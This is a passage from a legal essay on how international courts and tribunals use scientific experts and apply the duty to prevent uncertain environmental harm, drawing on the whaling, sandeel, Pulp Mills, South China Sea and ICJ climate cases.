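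Japan passed the first part of the test, because its scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data. The judges rejected a stricter definition of research that Australia had taken largely from one of its experts, saying that it described well-conceived research rather than the meaning of the treaty. Killing whales was also not unreasonable in itself, since both sides agreed that a whale's stomach contents and internal organs can only be examined by killing it. The case therefore depended on how many whales Japan planned to kill.

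### How many whales a study needs

Under JARPA II, Japan planned to kill 850 minke whales a year, give or take 10 per cent, about twice as many as before. It also planned to kill 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, two species the earlier programme had not killed. Japan said it needed the increase because it now wanted to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and model how whale species compete for food.

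The number of whales a study needs depends heavily on what its designers want to detect and how long they are willing to wait. One aim of JARPA II was to detect changes in the pregnancy rate of mature female minke whales. The figures below come from Japan's research plan and assume a starting rate of 90 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the pregnancy rate that the study should detect | Whales needed each year over 6 years | Whales needed each year over 12 years |
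|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5 per cent | 663 | 87 |
| 2 per cent | 348 | 45 |
| 3 per cent | 138 | 18 |

Australia accepted the formula behind these figures. The judges said they could not tell whether one rate of change was scientifically better to look for than another. But they could ask why Japan had chosen six years and a range of 1 to 1.5 per cent, when other choices would have spared hundreds of whales a year. The plan explained such choices for only one of the six measurements behind the total, the age at which minke whales mature. Japan's choices also consistently led to a total of about 850, which supported Australia's theory that Japan had started with that number and worked backwards.

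For fin and humpback whales, Japan used a twelve-year period, although it planned to review the programme every six years. Japan calculated that it needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect the change in age of maturity it was looking for, but it settled on 50 without explaining why. This also weakened the case for the minke figure, which Japan had justified by the need to compare species.

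Australia's experts were Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Nick Gales, chief scientist of Australia's Antarctic programme. Japan's was Lars Walløe, a professor emeritus at the University of Oslo. Opposing lawyers cross-examined all three. Mangel said a smaller catch could give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute this.

Walløe defended the programme and thought the minke figure was about right, based on his own calculations, which he did not give the Court. But he conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly, that the six-year period was "arbitrary", and that funding seemed to have influenced the numbers, which he did not find objectionable. He called the fin whale plan "not very well conceived", because most fin whales lived north of the research area and the ships could take only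 the smaller ones.

The judges could therefore rely largely on points that the experts on both sides accepted. They did not try to settle the scientific disagreements, such as whether the wax plugs in whales' ears reliably indicate age.

During the hearings, a judge asked what studies Japan had done of non-lethal methods. Japan produced two documents, both about the earlier programme. One was a one-page summary of a disagreement among scientists. The other was an unpublished 2007 paper that called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research. The convention allowed Japan to sell the meat, but the Court held that a government may not fund its research by killing more whales than the research reasonably requires.

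### What Japan actually caught

By the time of the judgment, the Court could also compare the plan with the actual catches. Japan caught 853 minke whales in the first season, but averaged only about 450 a year and caught 103 in 2012–13. In seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan blamed a fire on its main ship and sabotage by anti-whaling activists, and said it had spared the humpbacks at the request of the Commission's chair. The judges accepted that sabotage might have contributed, but noted that catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan described.

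Japan argued that the smaller catch could still produce useful results if the research took longer or Japan accepted less accuracy. This damaged its case because it suggested that the programme had never needed 850 whales. Japan also kept the same targets and objectives, even though almost all its lethal samples came from one species and could hardly be used to compare species.

After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives.

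By twelve votes to four, the Court held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had properly submitted its plan to the Commission's scientific committee before issuing the first permits. Japan lost because of what was in the plan, whereas Uruguay and Costa Rica had skipped procedural steps but won on the question of harm.

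The judges said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning before it issued new permits. Japan then excluded disputes about living marine resources from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2015 it began another Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It left the convention in 2019 and stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

### Sandeels and seabirds

Sandeels are small fish that North Sea seabirds such as puffins and kittiwakes eat. Danish boats take most of the catch, largely for fishmeal and oil. In March 2024, to protect the birds, the British and Scottish governments closed the English and Scottish waters of the North Sea to sandeel fishing. The European Union challenged the closures under its post-Brexit trade agreement with Britain, which requires each side to base its fishing measures on the "best available scientific advice" and to have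 regard to whether they are proportionate. Penelope Ridings, who had represented New Zealand in the whaling case, chaired the three arbitrators.

Britain's advice for English waters came from its own conservation and fisheries agencies, which had updated a computer model of the North Sea built with software called Ecopath with Ecosim. The model sorts marine life into groups that eat one another and estimates how each group would change if fishing stopped. According to the text released by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025), the EU objected to the model's figures for deaths from fishing, to the way it grouped different sandeels together and different seabirds together, and to its treatment of where predators feed. These are serious objections. A model that ignores where birds feed, for example, may count fish they cannot reach as part of their food supply.

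The arbitrators considered separately what it means for a measure to be "based on" advice, what counts as scientific advice, and when that advice is the "best available", along with how the precautionary approach bears on the question. They examined the alleged flaws in the model one by one and, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, unanimously dismissed the claim that the closures lacked a basis in the best available scientific advice. A government can evidently meet that standard with an uncertain ecosystem model whose assumptions the other side disputes, though Britain still had to defend its model in detail.

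The arbitrators then assessed the English and Scottish closures separately, weighing the costs and benefits of each and considering whether an alternative measure was available. The Scottish closure passed, but the English one failed, again unanimously. The EU had a treaty right to full access during an adjustment period ending in June 2026, and the arbitrators found that ministers had not given proper weight to that right when they closed English waters. A perfect model would not have fixed this problem, because it lay in how ministers had weighed protecting birds against fishing access.

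Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Sandeels and Sovereignty* (2025) notes that both sides claimed victory. According to EU Reporter (2025), the European Commission stressed that a government's freedom to regulate has limits. The UK Government emphasised that it had won on the science, and promised a good-faith process to comply. A government can often correct a fault like this by weighing the interests again, and may then reach the same decision.

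### Good reasons and good decisions

This kind of review suits judges without scientific training. Sulyok (2023) argues in *Science, epistemology and legitimacy in environmental disputes* that judges lose legitimacy if they try to find the scientifically correct answer, which they lack the competence to do, or if they engage too little with the science. The whaling judgment seems to avoid both mistakes. The judges needed some statistics to follow the argument, but comparing 50 with 131 required no scientific training.

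Judging how a government decided also leaves it room to be cautious. Hungary lost the Danube case partly because its own scientists were unsure about the danger, and it had to prove a peril to excuse breaking a treaty. Britain only had to show a sound basis for a choice that its treaty left to it, so it won on the science even though the EU had criticized its model on several grounds.

But the same restraint protects incautious governments. Lowland's ban on bottled water and Upland's licence for the factory would probably both survive this review. This works in trade because each country can decide what to allow into its own market, but Upland and Lowland share one river. If judges uphold both decisions, Upland decides what happens to the water, because it is the government acting on the river.

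A bad decision can also pass if the government documents it well. If Japan had given a plausible reason for each choice behind the figure of 850, the judges would have had much less to criticise, since they had said they would not judge the merit of its objectives. They could still have checked the paperwork against the catch figures and the shortage of scientific papers, but only because the programme had been running for years. Judges have little besides the paperwork before a factory opens, or before a company releases an AI system based on a written argument that it is safe.

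Conversely, a sound decision made in a hurry can fail because the government recorded too little of its reasoning. A minister who closes a fishery within days because the birds are starving may have excellent reasons and very little on file. The International Court of Justice said that Japan's poor transparency did not necessarily mean that its choices lacked scientific justification. Governments can sometimes fill the gaps later. Japan tried to do so at the hearings, but it gave one reason for its six-year period, withdrew it and then gave another. In trade law, provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement can help.

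*Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* finds that WTO rulings have never given a strong reason for their standard of review, and argues that the standard should vary with the kind of risk. That would make sense for the river. Judges could check a forecast of dry summers closely against a century of records, but they could ask for little more than coherent reasoning about the mud. The drawback is that Upland and Lowland would then argue about which kind of risk they faced, and each would bring its hydrologists to court again.

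## How judges use scientific experts

International tribunals can get scientific advice in seven ways, which differ mainly in who picks the scientists and in what a government can do if it thinks one of them is wrong.

| How the science arrives | Who picks the scientists | What the parties can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists speaking as counsel | Each party | Reply in their own speeches |
| Party experts | Each party | Cross-examine them |
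| Court-appointed experts (Article 50 of the ICJ Statute) | The judges | Comment on the report |
| Experts sitting with the judges (Article 289 of the law of the sea convention) | The judges, after consulting the parties | Comment on the choice |
| Informal advisers | The judges or their staff | Nothing, because nobody tells them |
| Panel-chosen experts at the WTO | The panel, after consulting the parties | Object to names, comment on answers, ask questions at a meeting |
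| Standing scientific bodies | Governments and international agencies, before any dispute | Contest the body's reports |

### The Pulp Mills dissent

In the Pulp Mills case, both Argentina and Uruguay put scientists on their legal teams. A scientist who appears as counsel does not swear an oath or take questions from the other side, so the other side can respond to an overstated finding only in its own arguments. In its 2010 judgment, the International Court of Justice said it would rather have heard the scientists as expert witnesses, but it weighed the evidence without outside help.

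Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (2010) that an ordinary court cannot tell by itself whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model suits a river better, or which chain of causes leads to an algal bloom. They said their colleagues had asked "a few token questions", withdrawn to deliberate, and then faulted Argentina for failing to prove claims that the judges could not fully understand. They did not conclude that the mill had polluted the river, but they thought the Court's method was too flawed for anyone to say whether it had.

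The dissenters described two alternatives. Under Article 62 of its Rules, the Court could have told the parties to produce experts whom both sides and the judges could question. Under Article 50 of the Statute, it could have commissioned an opinion from anyone it chose, at any stage. The parties could then have commented on the opinion but, in the dissenters' view, could not have cross-examined the experts who wrote it.

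The Court had used Article 50 before. In the Corfu Channel case it sent three naval experts to find out whether lookouts on the Albanian coast could have seen ships laying mines. In 1984 it appointed an expert, at the request of both parties, to help draw the sea boundary between Canada and the United States. Judge Yusuf voted with the majority in Pulp Mills, but in *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* he wrote that the Court should have used Article 50 again. He thought an expert report would have given both governments more confidence in how the Court evaluated their data, and he saw no practical obstacles to an inquiry on the River Uruguay.

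Independent experts might not have changed the result, because by 2010 the judges had measurements from the working mill. The dissent is more persuasive about forecasts. The 1975 river treaty let either government bring a disagreement about a planned project to the Court. Al-Khasawneh and Simma read this as asking the judges to assess a project's risks before it was built. They thought judges could do this only with outside scientists, because it requires understanding causes that interact and effects that build up over long periods. McDermott likewise argues in *International Environmental Disputes and the Need for Court-Commissioned Independent Experts* that the Court should use its investigative powers to identify long-term effects before it reaches legal conclusions.

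The usual worry about court-appointed experts is that they end up deciding the case. The dissenters wanted judges to keep the legal work, such as interpreting the treaty and applying the burden of proof, but accepted that scientists might be indispensable in working out what "significant" damage means in a particular case. That division would be hard to maintain in the river dispute, because if the Court's own hydrologist reported that the mud releases the solvent, the judges would have little left to decide.

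### What changed afterwards

Parties have largely stopped presenting their scientists as counsel, according to the law scholars Michael Becker and Cecily Rose in Verfassungsblog's *The Return of Not-Quite "Phantom Experts"?* (2024). Both sides called experts in the whaling case, in the dispute over Costa Rica's road and in a case between Chile and Bolivia about the Silala, a small river that crosses their border. Becker and Rose say this has arguably helped the Court engage with scientific evidence.

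Cross-examination is good at getting experts to concede points, as Japan's expert did in the whaling case. It can also narrow a dispute. The hydrologists in the Silala case agreed that old channels on the Bolivian side increased the flow into Chile, but disagreed about how much. The two governments eventually agreed on so much that the Court had little left to decide when it ruled in 2022.

But each government calls the witness it expects to help it, and the result depends partly on the lawyers' skill at questioning. In the river dispute, the judges would not learn from cross-examination which assumption about the mud is right.

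The Court has also appointed its own experts twice since Pulp Mills. Two of them examined the stretch of coast where Costa Rica and Nicaragua disagreed about the starting point of their sea boundary. Four others helped estimate what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for losses in a war that had ended in 2003. Like the naval experts in 1948, they established what a place was like or what had already happened. The Court has apparently never appointed an expert to forecast harm.

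Article 289 of the law of the sea convention also lets a tribunal, in consultation with the parties, select at least two scientists to sit with the judges without a vote. The judges can then ask for explanations while they deliberate, when they are most likely to notice what they have misunderstood. However, the parties do not hear these explanations and so cannot respond to them. Tribunals do not appear to have used the article. They have preferred experts who write reports. For example, in an arbitration between Guyana and Suriname that ended in 2007, the arbitrators gave a hydrographer specific points to examine and let both governments comment on his report before adopting it.

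The ICJ has nevertheless received private advice of this kind from informal advisers, whom critics call *experts fantômes*, or phantom experts. Al-Khasawneh and Simma quoted a former president of the Court, Robert Jennings, who wrote that it had "not infrequently" used cartographers, hydrographers and other specialists without telling the parties. According to the Court's registrar at the time, these advisers became temporary staff members, bound by an oath of confidentiality, and their conclusions never became public. The dissenters could excuse this for technical details at the margins of a case. But they objected that in a dispute that depends on science, a government could lose because of an error it never had the chance to correct.

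### Reefs in the South China Sea

In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. One of its complaints concerned seven coral reefs in the Spratly Islands, on which China had been building artificial islands. China refused to take part, so there was no opposing side to cross-examine the Philippines' reef expert, Kent Carpenter.

In *The South China Sea Arbitration*, the arbitrators could appoint independent experts after seeking the views of the Philippines and China. Before they appointed a hydrographer, they sent both governments his curriculum vitae, his declaration of independence and a draft of his instructions. China did not reply, and the Philippines asked them to add to the instructions that the tribunal, rather than the expert, would decide legal questions.

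In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), the tribunal appointed three marine scientists, Sebastian Ferse, Peter Mumby and Selina Ward, to advise on the reefs. China opposed a site visit, and the scientists relied heavily on satellite and aerial images. The tribunal noted that China had created about 12.8 million square metres of land on the reefs since the end of 2013. The scientists cited a study of satellite images that found the work had destroyed up to 60 per cent of the shallow reef habitat there.

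The tribunal also had its experts test statements by Chinese officials and scientists, which partly made up for China's absence. Chinese scientists had claimed, for example, that the builders tried to avoid the months when certain fish spawn, but the images showed building in those months. The Chinese scientists also thought that damaged reefs could begin to recover within five to ten years, and recover fully in 50 to 100, if China took effective measures. In *Assessment of the potential environmental consequences of construction activities on seven reefs*, Ferse, Mumby and Ward answered that large parts of the reefs were gone for good, and that elsewhere recovery was uncertain and the largest corals would need more than a century to regrow.

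Their report largely confirmed Carpenter's, but they thought he had overstated some of the damage and understated other parts. This is a good reason to appoint independent experts even when only one side appears. The scientists also expected the damage to affect fisheries well beyond the seven reefs, but said that a lack of studies made the size of this effect difficult to quantify.

The arbitrators wrote that they had "no doubt" about devastating and long-lasting damage, and found that China had breached its duties to protect the marine environment. The case was easier than most about future harm because dredgers had already buried the reefs and the result was visible from space. The forecasts concerned how long the damage would last.

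### Two members of a committee

Trade panels have the most experience with experts. In disputes over health measures, the SPS Agreement says that a panel "should seek advice from experts" whom it chooses in consultation with the parties. Panels usually appoint three to six experts, who answer questions in writing and then attend a meeting where the panel and the governments can question them.

The panel in the second round of the hormone dispute consulted its experts individually because it feared that a group would produce a bland consensus text, and it wanted to hear minority views. International organisations and the parties suggested 71 people, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent their details. All but one of the 35 faced an objection from at least one party. The objecting parties considered some too inexperienced, while others had worked for a government in the dispute, taken money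 from drug companies or helped to approve the hormones.

Two of the six scientists the panel chose were Jacques Boisseau, a former head of France's veterinary medicines agency, and Alan Boobis, a toxicologist at Imperial College London. Both had served on the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). Two UN agencies run the committee, and its assessments are the basis for international food standards. When it assessed three of the six hormones in 1999, Boisseau was its chair and Boobis was one of the two rapporteurs who drafted its report. The EC argued that the committee's work on the hormones was outdated and inadequate, and objected to both men.

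The panel kept Boisseau and Boobis. It reasoned that scientists are used to reviewing studies that contradict their own, and that people who knew the committee's work could explain it. It then asked all six experts 62 written questions, including whether the EC's risk assessment was sound. Boisseau answered 59 and Boobis 45, while the other four answered between 4 and 31 each. Boisseau repeatedly judged the EC's assessment by comparing it with the committee's conclusions.

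The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2008 that this had violated the EC's right to a fair process. Under its test, a panel must not appoint an expert if there are objective grounds for "justifiable doubts" about that person's independence or impartiality. It found such grounds because the panel had asked the two men to evaluate a direct attack on their own work. The Appellate Body thought anybody in that position would naturally tend to "favour or defend JECFA's approach", even though the committee decides by consensus, because members would identify with a consensus they had helped to reach. Strong views alone did not disqualify an expert, since the Appellate Body expected experts to have them. The drug-company money that Boobis had received did not disqualify him either, because the EC had not linked those companies to the hormones.

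The ruling is fair to the EC, but it makes experts harder to find. Only six available candidates had extensive experience of risk analysis, and at least one party had objected to each. Canada warned that excluding the committee's members would make it very difficult to cover every subject. In a small field, the people who know most have usually written the standard assessment, criticised it in public or worked for the industry. Someone with no such history may know too little to help. The Appellate Body accepted that panels face this difficulty but held that fairness comes first.

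A panel can reduce the problem by asking some people to explain a committee's work and others to assess criticism of it. This panel had also sent questions to the committee as an institution, so it could have used those answers to learn what the committee had done and asked outside scientists whether the EC's criticisms were respectable. The Appellate Body seems to have left this option open, since it objected to the breadth of the questions put to the experts as well as to the choice of experts.

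The same test would be awkward for disputes over frontier AI, where many of the best-informed people work for the companies that build the models. A researcher employed by the company whose model was in dispute would surely fail. Someone who had taken money from elsewhere in the industry might pass, as Boobis did on the question of funding.

### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is also a standing body that reports by consensus. Its scientists review published climate research, and governments approve its report summaries line by line. The IPCC became the ICJ's main scientific source after March 2023, when the UN General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion on what international law requires of states regarding climate change.

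On 26 November 2024, six days before the hearings opened, the judges met IPCC authors in The Hague. The meeting was meant to improve the Court's understanding of the panel's key findings, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court meets with scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2024). The Court named nine scientists, led by the panel's chair, Jim Skea, but did not publish the questions or the answers.

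Becker and Rose accepted that some judges might need a crash course in climate science, but they objected to holding it in private. The Court's rules provide for experts who swear an oath and answer questions, but they don't seem to provide for private meetings. In Verfassungsblog, Becker and Rose compared the scientists to the earlier phantom experts, except that this time the Court had announced the meeting and named the scientists. They suggested the Court could have given the participating governments a transcript, or put its questions to the scientists in writing. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes hears experts in private too, but it usually lets the parties' lawyers attend, keeps a record and describes the evidence in its judgment.

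Nicholas Robinson, an environmental lawyer at Pace University, replied that the IPCC's reports are public, that other scientists review them extensively and that governments discuss them before their release. He added that no participant had objected to the meeting. His answer is good for the reports but weaker for anything the scientists said aloud, since a remark about how much to trust a particular model would not have gone through that review.

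In its July 2025 opinion, the Court relied "primarily on the IPCC reports, which participants agree constitute the best available science". It repeated the panel's expressions of certainty, such as "very likely" and "high confidence", without converting them into a legal standard of proof. It also accepted forecasts, including a best estimate that the world will reach 1.5°C of warming between 2021 and 2040, and between 1.4°C and 4.4°C at the end of the century, depending on emissions.

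Ten years earlier, in the case about Costa Rica's road, the Court had faulted Nicaragua for relying on modelling and estimates. Climate forecasts also rest on modelling, although decades of measurements support them. The Court could accept them easily because no participant contested them, and because an advisory opinion does not find any particular state responsible. A government sued over its emissions will have much more reason to dispute the science.

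In *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Sulyok counts 76 uses of "science" or "scientific" in the opinion. She thinks the Court could hardly have relied on climate science so heavily without the meeting. But she shows that judges who accept the same data can draw different legal conclusions from it. Judges Yusuf and Nolte both used the IPCC's figures, but Yusuf stressed that industrialised countries have produced a much larger share of emissions since 1850, while Nolte pointed out that about 42 per cent of all emissions since then date from after 1990, and that emerging economies now dominate emissions. Sulyok argues that judges must not contradict robust science, but that science cannot determine who is legally responsible.

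The hormone dispute shows how much a tribunal's use of experts depends on the parties agreeing about the science. Like the IPCC, JECFA was an international body that worked by consensus, but one side rejected its conclusions, so its authority was also in dispute. If a state had challenged the IPCC's findings in the climate proceedings, the judges would have been receiving private briefings from the scientists who wrote the disputed reports. The Appellate Body would probably have called that unfair.

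### Disputes without a consensus

Courts usually have no scientific body like the IPCC to rely on. If they also appoint no experts, they tend to decide the case on the burden of proof, as the ICJ did in Pulp Mills, or to review how a government reached its decision.

Judges can also have a small expert body set up for one dispute, like the joint group that studied Singapore's land reclamation. In 2005, arbitrators ruling on Belgium's request to reopen the Iron Rhine, an old railway across the Netherlands, recommended that the two countries form a committee of independent experts within four months to work out the costs and benefits. The arbitrators also thought experts were better placed than judges to investigate which measures would meet the required level of environmental protection.

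The parties can go further and let experts decide. Sudan's government and the southern rebels of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement agreed to let a commission of experts define the boundaries of the Abyei area. When the government rejected the result, an arbitral tribunal reviewed whether the experts had exceeded their mandate, and in 2009 it redrew part of the boundary. As Mbengue notes, the tribunal observed that the commission assessed facts by scientific methods and the arbitrators by legal ones. This arrangement keeps judges out of the science, but it requires both sides to agree on the experts beforehand.

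None of these arrangements can produce a consensus that scientists have not reached. Three hydrologists asked about the mud in the river might disagree, or they might agree because the judges happened to pick three who favour the same model. In that case, the choice of experts would have decided the dispute.

The judges would learn more from narrower questions. They could ask what measurements would test each team's assumption, how long those would take, and whether either model is one that no competent hydrologist would use. Each expert should answer separately, so the judges can see any disagreement. The answers would help the judges decide whether to wait for better data and what to order in the meantime, though they would not show whether the water will stay clean.

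A standing scientific body takes a long time to gain the authority that the IPCC had in The Hague. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, and it first called human influence on warming "unequivocal" in a 2021 report. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI, but it is much younger. A tribunal ruling on an AI dispute in the next few years would probably have to find its own experts, and at least one party would object to most of them.

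## The duty to prevent harm that is not yet certain

Experts can only help with the question that a legal rule raises. In most of the disputes so far, that question was whether some harm had happened or would happen, and the claimants struggled to answer it. Other rules require something that is easier to prove. For example, a driver who runs a red light breaks the law whether or not she would have hit anyone, so the police only have to prove that she ran it.

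International law has a similar rule, the duty of prevention, which requires a state to exercise due diligence so that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to the environment elsewhere. Because the duty concerns conduct, Lowland could win by showing that Upland licensed the solvent factory carelessly, even while the river is clean. But Upland would not have breached the duty if it took all reasonable care and the solvent poisoned the water anyway.

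### From neighbours to the whole environment

The duty began with bilateral disputes. The Trail Smelter arbitrators applied it to fumes in 1941. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

In 1996 the ICJ extended the duty beyond neighbours in an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It said states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states "or of areas beyond national control", which would include the high seas. The Court found that environmental law did not specifically prohibit nuclear weapons and only supplied factors for a state to weigh when it used force. It did not explain how anyone would prove a breach of the general obligation.

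The Pulp Mills judgment of 2010 held that the duty of prevention requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. It treated this as a duty of due diligence, under which the state must adopt rules, enforce them, and supervise the companies they cover.

### The duty to look first

In Pulp Mills, the ICJ also held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. A state that skips the assessment has not exercised due diligence, so a claimant can check whether the state met this part of the duty.

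The Court left the content of the assessment to each state's own law, subject to the seriousness of the project and its likely effects. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not properly considered other sites for the mill or consulted people living nearby, but lost on both points. Uruguay had produced an assessment, and international law set very few requirements for its content.

Costa Rica did not carry out an environmental impact assessment before it built its road beside the San Juan River. In its 2015 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a government must first find out whether a project creates a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the government must carry out a full assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the state that might be harmed.

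The judges decided that the road did create such a risk, mainly because of its size and location. It was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for about 108 kilometres, so soil washed off it could easily reach the water. Costa Rica argued that tension with Nicaragua had created an emergency that exempted it, and pointed to studies it had made once the work was well under way. The Court accepted neither argument. In the joined case about dredging, Nicaragua's 2006 study, made before the work started, found no significant effect on the flow of the Costa Rican river concerned. The experts on both sides later agreed, so Nicaragua did not need a full assessment.

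The same judgment thus found that the road created a risk of significant harm and that Nicaragua had not proved any significant harm. These findings are consistent because the judges assessed the risk from what Costa Rica could have known when it planned the road, and the harm from what Nicaragua could show afterwards. A claim about risk can therefore be much easier for a claimant to prove. Nicaragua needed years of sediment data for the claim about harm, which it lost, but it could win the claim about risk with a map and the lack of an environmental impact assessment.

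The Court declared that Costa Rica had broken the law but refused to order compensation or repairs for that breach. A government that expects nothing worse than a declaration may decide to skip the study.

### Plausible indications

An assessment does not help much if the government may ignore its findings because the science is unsettled. ITLOS addressed this in a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining. A company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru wanted to sponsor a company but worried about its liability if something went wrong. The International Seabed Authority then asked ITLOS what sponsors have to do. Nobody had yet mined these areas commercially, so there was little evidence about the damage mining might do.

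In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber held that states that sponsor seabed mining must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A sponsoring state that disregards such indications has failed to exercise due diligence. The seabed mining regulations already required precaution, which made the non-binding Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration binding on sponsoring states. But the Chamber held that due diligence requires precaution even without the regulations.

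"Plausible indications" is a low threshold. Hungary had to prove a "grave and imminent peril" to excuse stopping work on the Danube dams. A state that relies on the 2011 opinion only has to point to some positive sign of danger, slightly more than Australia needed for its temporary order against French nuclear tests. The Chamber traced the idea to the call for "prudence and caution" in the 1999 tuna order.

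Due diligence also varies with the activity. The Chamber thought that risk generally rises from looking for minerals to exploring a deposit in detail to mining it, and that the riskier stages require more care. New knowledge can also make earlier precautions inadequate. At the time of the opinion, only the Authority's newer regulations explicitly required "best environmental practices", but the Chamber read the older ones as requiring them too.

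One requirement in the regulations addresses the problem Hungary faced, that only a working project could supply the data. Mining companies and their sponsors must help set up one zone where they measure the effects of mining and another that they leave undisturbed for comparison. They will still learn about the damage partly by causing it, but in a limited area.

ITLOS applied the same approach to climate change on 21 May 2024, after a group of small island states asked what the law of the sea requires. It advised that greenhouse gas emissions can count as pollution of the sea, and that states must meet a "stringent" standard of due diligence in preventing it. They need effective laws, procedures and enforcement, particularly because private companies carry out most of the activities that cause the emissions. States with more resources must do more. ITLOS also advised that complying with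 the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, does not automatically satisfy the law of the sea.

In its 2024 opinion, ITLOS said that judging a risk means considering both the probability and the severity of harm. The calculation about closing Upland's factory also combined the two, but it used the size of the possible loss to argue for accepting weaker proof. In the ITLOS opinion, the size of the possible loss determines how much care a state must take. Bills's work on the ICJ raised the difficulty that judges tend to ask for more proof when the accusation is graver. The ITLOS approach avoids this because failing to study a river is a modest accusation against Upland, however terrible the possible result.

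### What the climate opinion requires

The ICJ gave its own climate opinion on 23 July 2025, at the request of the UN General Assembly. The opinion was unanimous, which the American Society of International Law (ASIL) says had happened in only four earlier advisory opinions. The central passage on prevention, paragraphs 272 to 300 of the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), draws heavily on the two ITLOS opinions.

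Under the opinion, a risk of significant harm is enough to trigger the duty, even if no harm has happened yet. States must use the best available science, meaning the IPCC's reports, to decide what counts as significant harm to the climate. Many small contributions can add up to a significant risk even if nobody can say exactly how much each state is responsible for. This matters a good deal for dangers with many sources, since Nicaragua's earlier case about the road failed partly because the road's share of the sediment was too small.

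How much a state must do depends partly on how good the evidence is. The Court did not set this out as a scale, but its opinion, the 2011 seabed opinion and the law of the sea convention together come close to one:

| State of the evidence | What the state must do | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe that a planned activity may seriously pollute the sea | Assess the effects, as far as practicable, and report the results | Law of the sea convention, Article 206 |
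| Insufficient science, but plausible indications of a risk | Not disregard the risk | 2011 opinion, paragraph 131; 2025 opinion, paragraph 294 |
| Reliable scientific evidence of a risk of significant harm | Take appropriate measures to prevent it | 2025 opinion, paragraph 293 |
| Generally recognised evidence that significant harm is highly probable | Meet a more demanding standard of care | 2025 opinion, paragraph 283 |

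Paragraph 283 makes it harder for a government to stay near the top of this table by not investigating a risk, because due diligence requires states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to judge how probable and serious the harm is. A gap in knowledge can therefore count against the state creating the risk, whereas in the Danube case it counted against Hungary, the state that feared the harm. The Court made an exception for states that lack the resources to obtain the science or to act on it properly.

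The Court also adopted the Chamber's view that precaution is part of due diligence. States should not refrain from preventive action or delay it because the science is uncertain. This is a stronger statement than that of the seabed opinion, which fourteen years earlier had described a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. However, the Court said that precaution guides the standard of conduct "where applicable", and did not explain when it applies.

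Precaution can also be a reason against using a remedy. The Court said states should use "prudence and caution" with preventive technologies that carry risks of their own. In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, a short paper on the opinion, Foster reads this as a warning against states acting alone, for instance by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. She praises the Court's treatment of precaution as thorough, but notes that it did not examine the different scientific routes to limiting warming to 1.5°C, including routes where temperatures first exceed that limit and then fall.

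Judge Charlesworth discussed precaution in more detail in a separate opinion, which, according to Foster, emphasised and clarified its role and connected it to the duty to assess environmental impacts. That connection is useful because governments decide whether to carry out an assessment when they know least about the risks. If only proven risks required an assessment, governments could avoid assessing the activities that scientists understand least. The University of Eastern Finland's *Climate Justice at the ICJ* adds that she analysed the unequal effects of climate change on different groups more fully than the Court did.

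The Court was more flexible about the form of assessments than about the need for them. Governments may use general procedures to assess the emissions of many similar activities together, but they must still assess particularly significant projects individually, possibly including the later effects of what those projects produce. Due diligence may also require them to notify and consult other states.

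In paragraph 300, the Court said that whether a risk exists, and whether a particular part of the duty applies, "should be determined objectively". A government that sincerely believed there was no danger could still be in breach. This test goes further than asking whether officials had some reason for their decision, but the Court did not say how closely judges should examine that decision. Suppose Upland studied the mud, relied on the hydrologists who predicted a 5 per cent risk and fitted a better filter. Lowland would argue that a 60 per cent risk required much more. Under an objective test, judges should not accept Upland's answer merely because it is Upland's, but they would still have to decide which hydrologists are right.

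In a later passage, the Court said that a state outside the climate treaties may in some cases meet its customary duties by co-operating as the members do. A state that does not co-operate in this way has the "full burden" of showing that its policies comply with those duties (paragraph 315). In Pulp Mills, the Court had refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe. The two positions are compatible, because a non-member has to show that its policies are adequate, not that its emissions are harmless. Even so, this burden is a significant concession to states worried about harm, and it makes staying outside a treaty less attractive.

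### A breach without damage

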